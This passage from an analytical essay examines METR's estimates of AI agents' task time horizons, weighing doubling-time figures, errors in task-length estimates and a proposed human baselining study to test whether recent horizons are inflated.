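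Noise at the end of the suite affects the model less than it affects METR's chart, because the model estimates an agent's ability from its results across all the tasks. The model's doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, is therefore some evidence that inflated horizons for the latest agents don't explain most of the fast growth. This result doesn't rule out a uniform stretch, because the model converts ability into hours using the relation between difficulty and recorded time. Random error flattens that relation, and a flatter relation turns the same gain in ability into more doublings.

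That conversion also has to hold far outside the data. At 167 hours a month, 125 years of work is about 250,000 hours, some 13 doublings beyond the longest task in version 1.1. Moss's intervals don't account for the possibility that difficulty stops rising steadily with log human time somewhere in that range. METR warned in January 2026 that the AI Futures Project's model depends heavily on how far growth departs from an exponential, and that plausible values of this parameter move its predicted date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

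### METR's estimates of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public agents reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. These tasks extend the suite in the range where the old one had become unreliable, which should reduce the edge effects described above.

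Even with the new tasks, the trend still depends on estimates of task length. METR's report covers "Difficulty Estimation and Baselining" together in an appendix, and the longest additions have estimated times, according to Newsroom America. Estimates therefore probably still determine much of the scale beyond a day of work. If they are all too long by the same factor as the estimates for shorter tasks, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time does not change. For the true doubling time to be 7 months instead of 3.6, the error would have to grow with task length. Over 18 months, the measured growth would be five doublings and the true growth 2.6, so the latest horizons would have to be more than five times too long relative to the earliest. A twofold error over the same period is easier to believe, and would make the true doubling time 4.5 months.

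The 27-hour estimate is also hard to compare with earlier ones. METR had published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months before, and corrected it to 12 hours in March. Going from 12 hours to 27 is 1.2 doublings, while a doubling time of 3.6 months implies 2.5 over nine months. If the best agent of November is on the trend, a leading agent in February should have had a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the same scale. The smaller increase could mean that the 12-hour figure was inflated, that the newer tasks are harder, or that the November agent is below the trend. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The 27-hour result is close to her original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks.

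METR could look for a stretch directly by timing people on some of the new tasks and checking whether the ratio of measured to estimated time changes with length. If the errors are as large as those it has found so far, METR would need one completed baseline on each of about 45 10-hour tasks and 45 40-hour tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference in that ratio. The 40-hour tasks alone would take around 1,800 hours of work, even if everyone succeeded.
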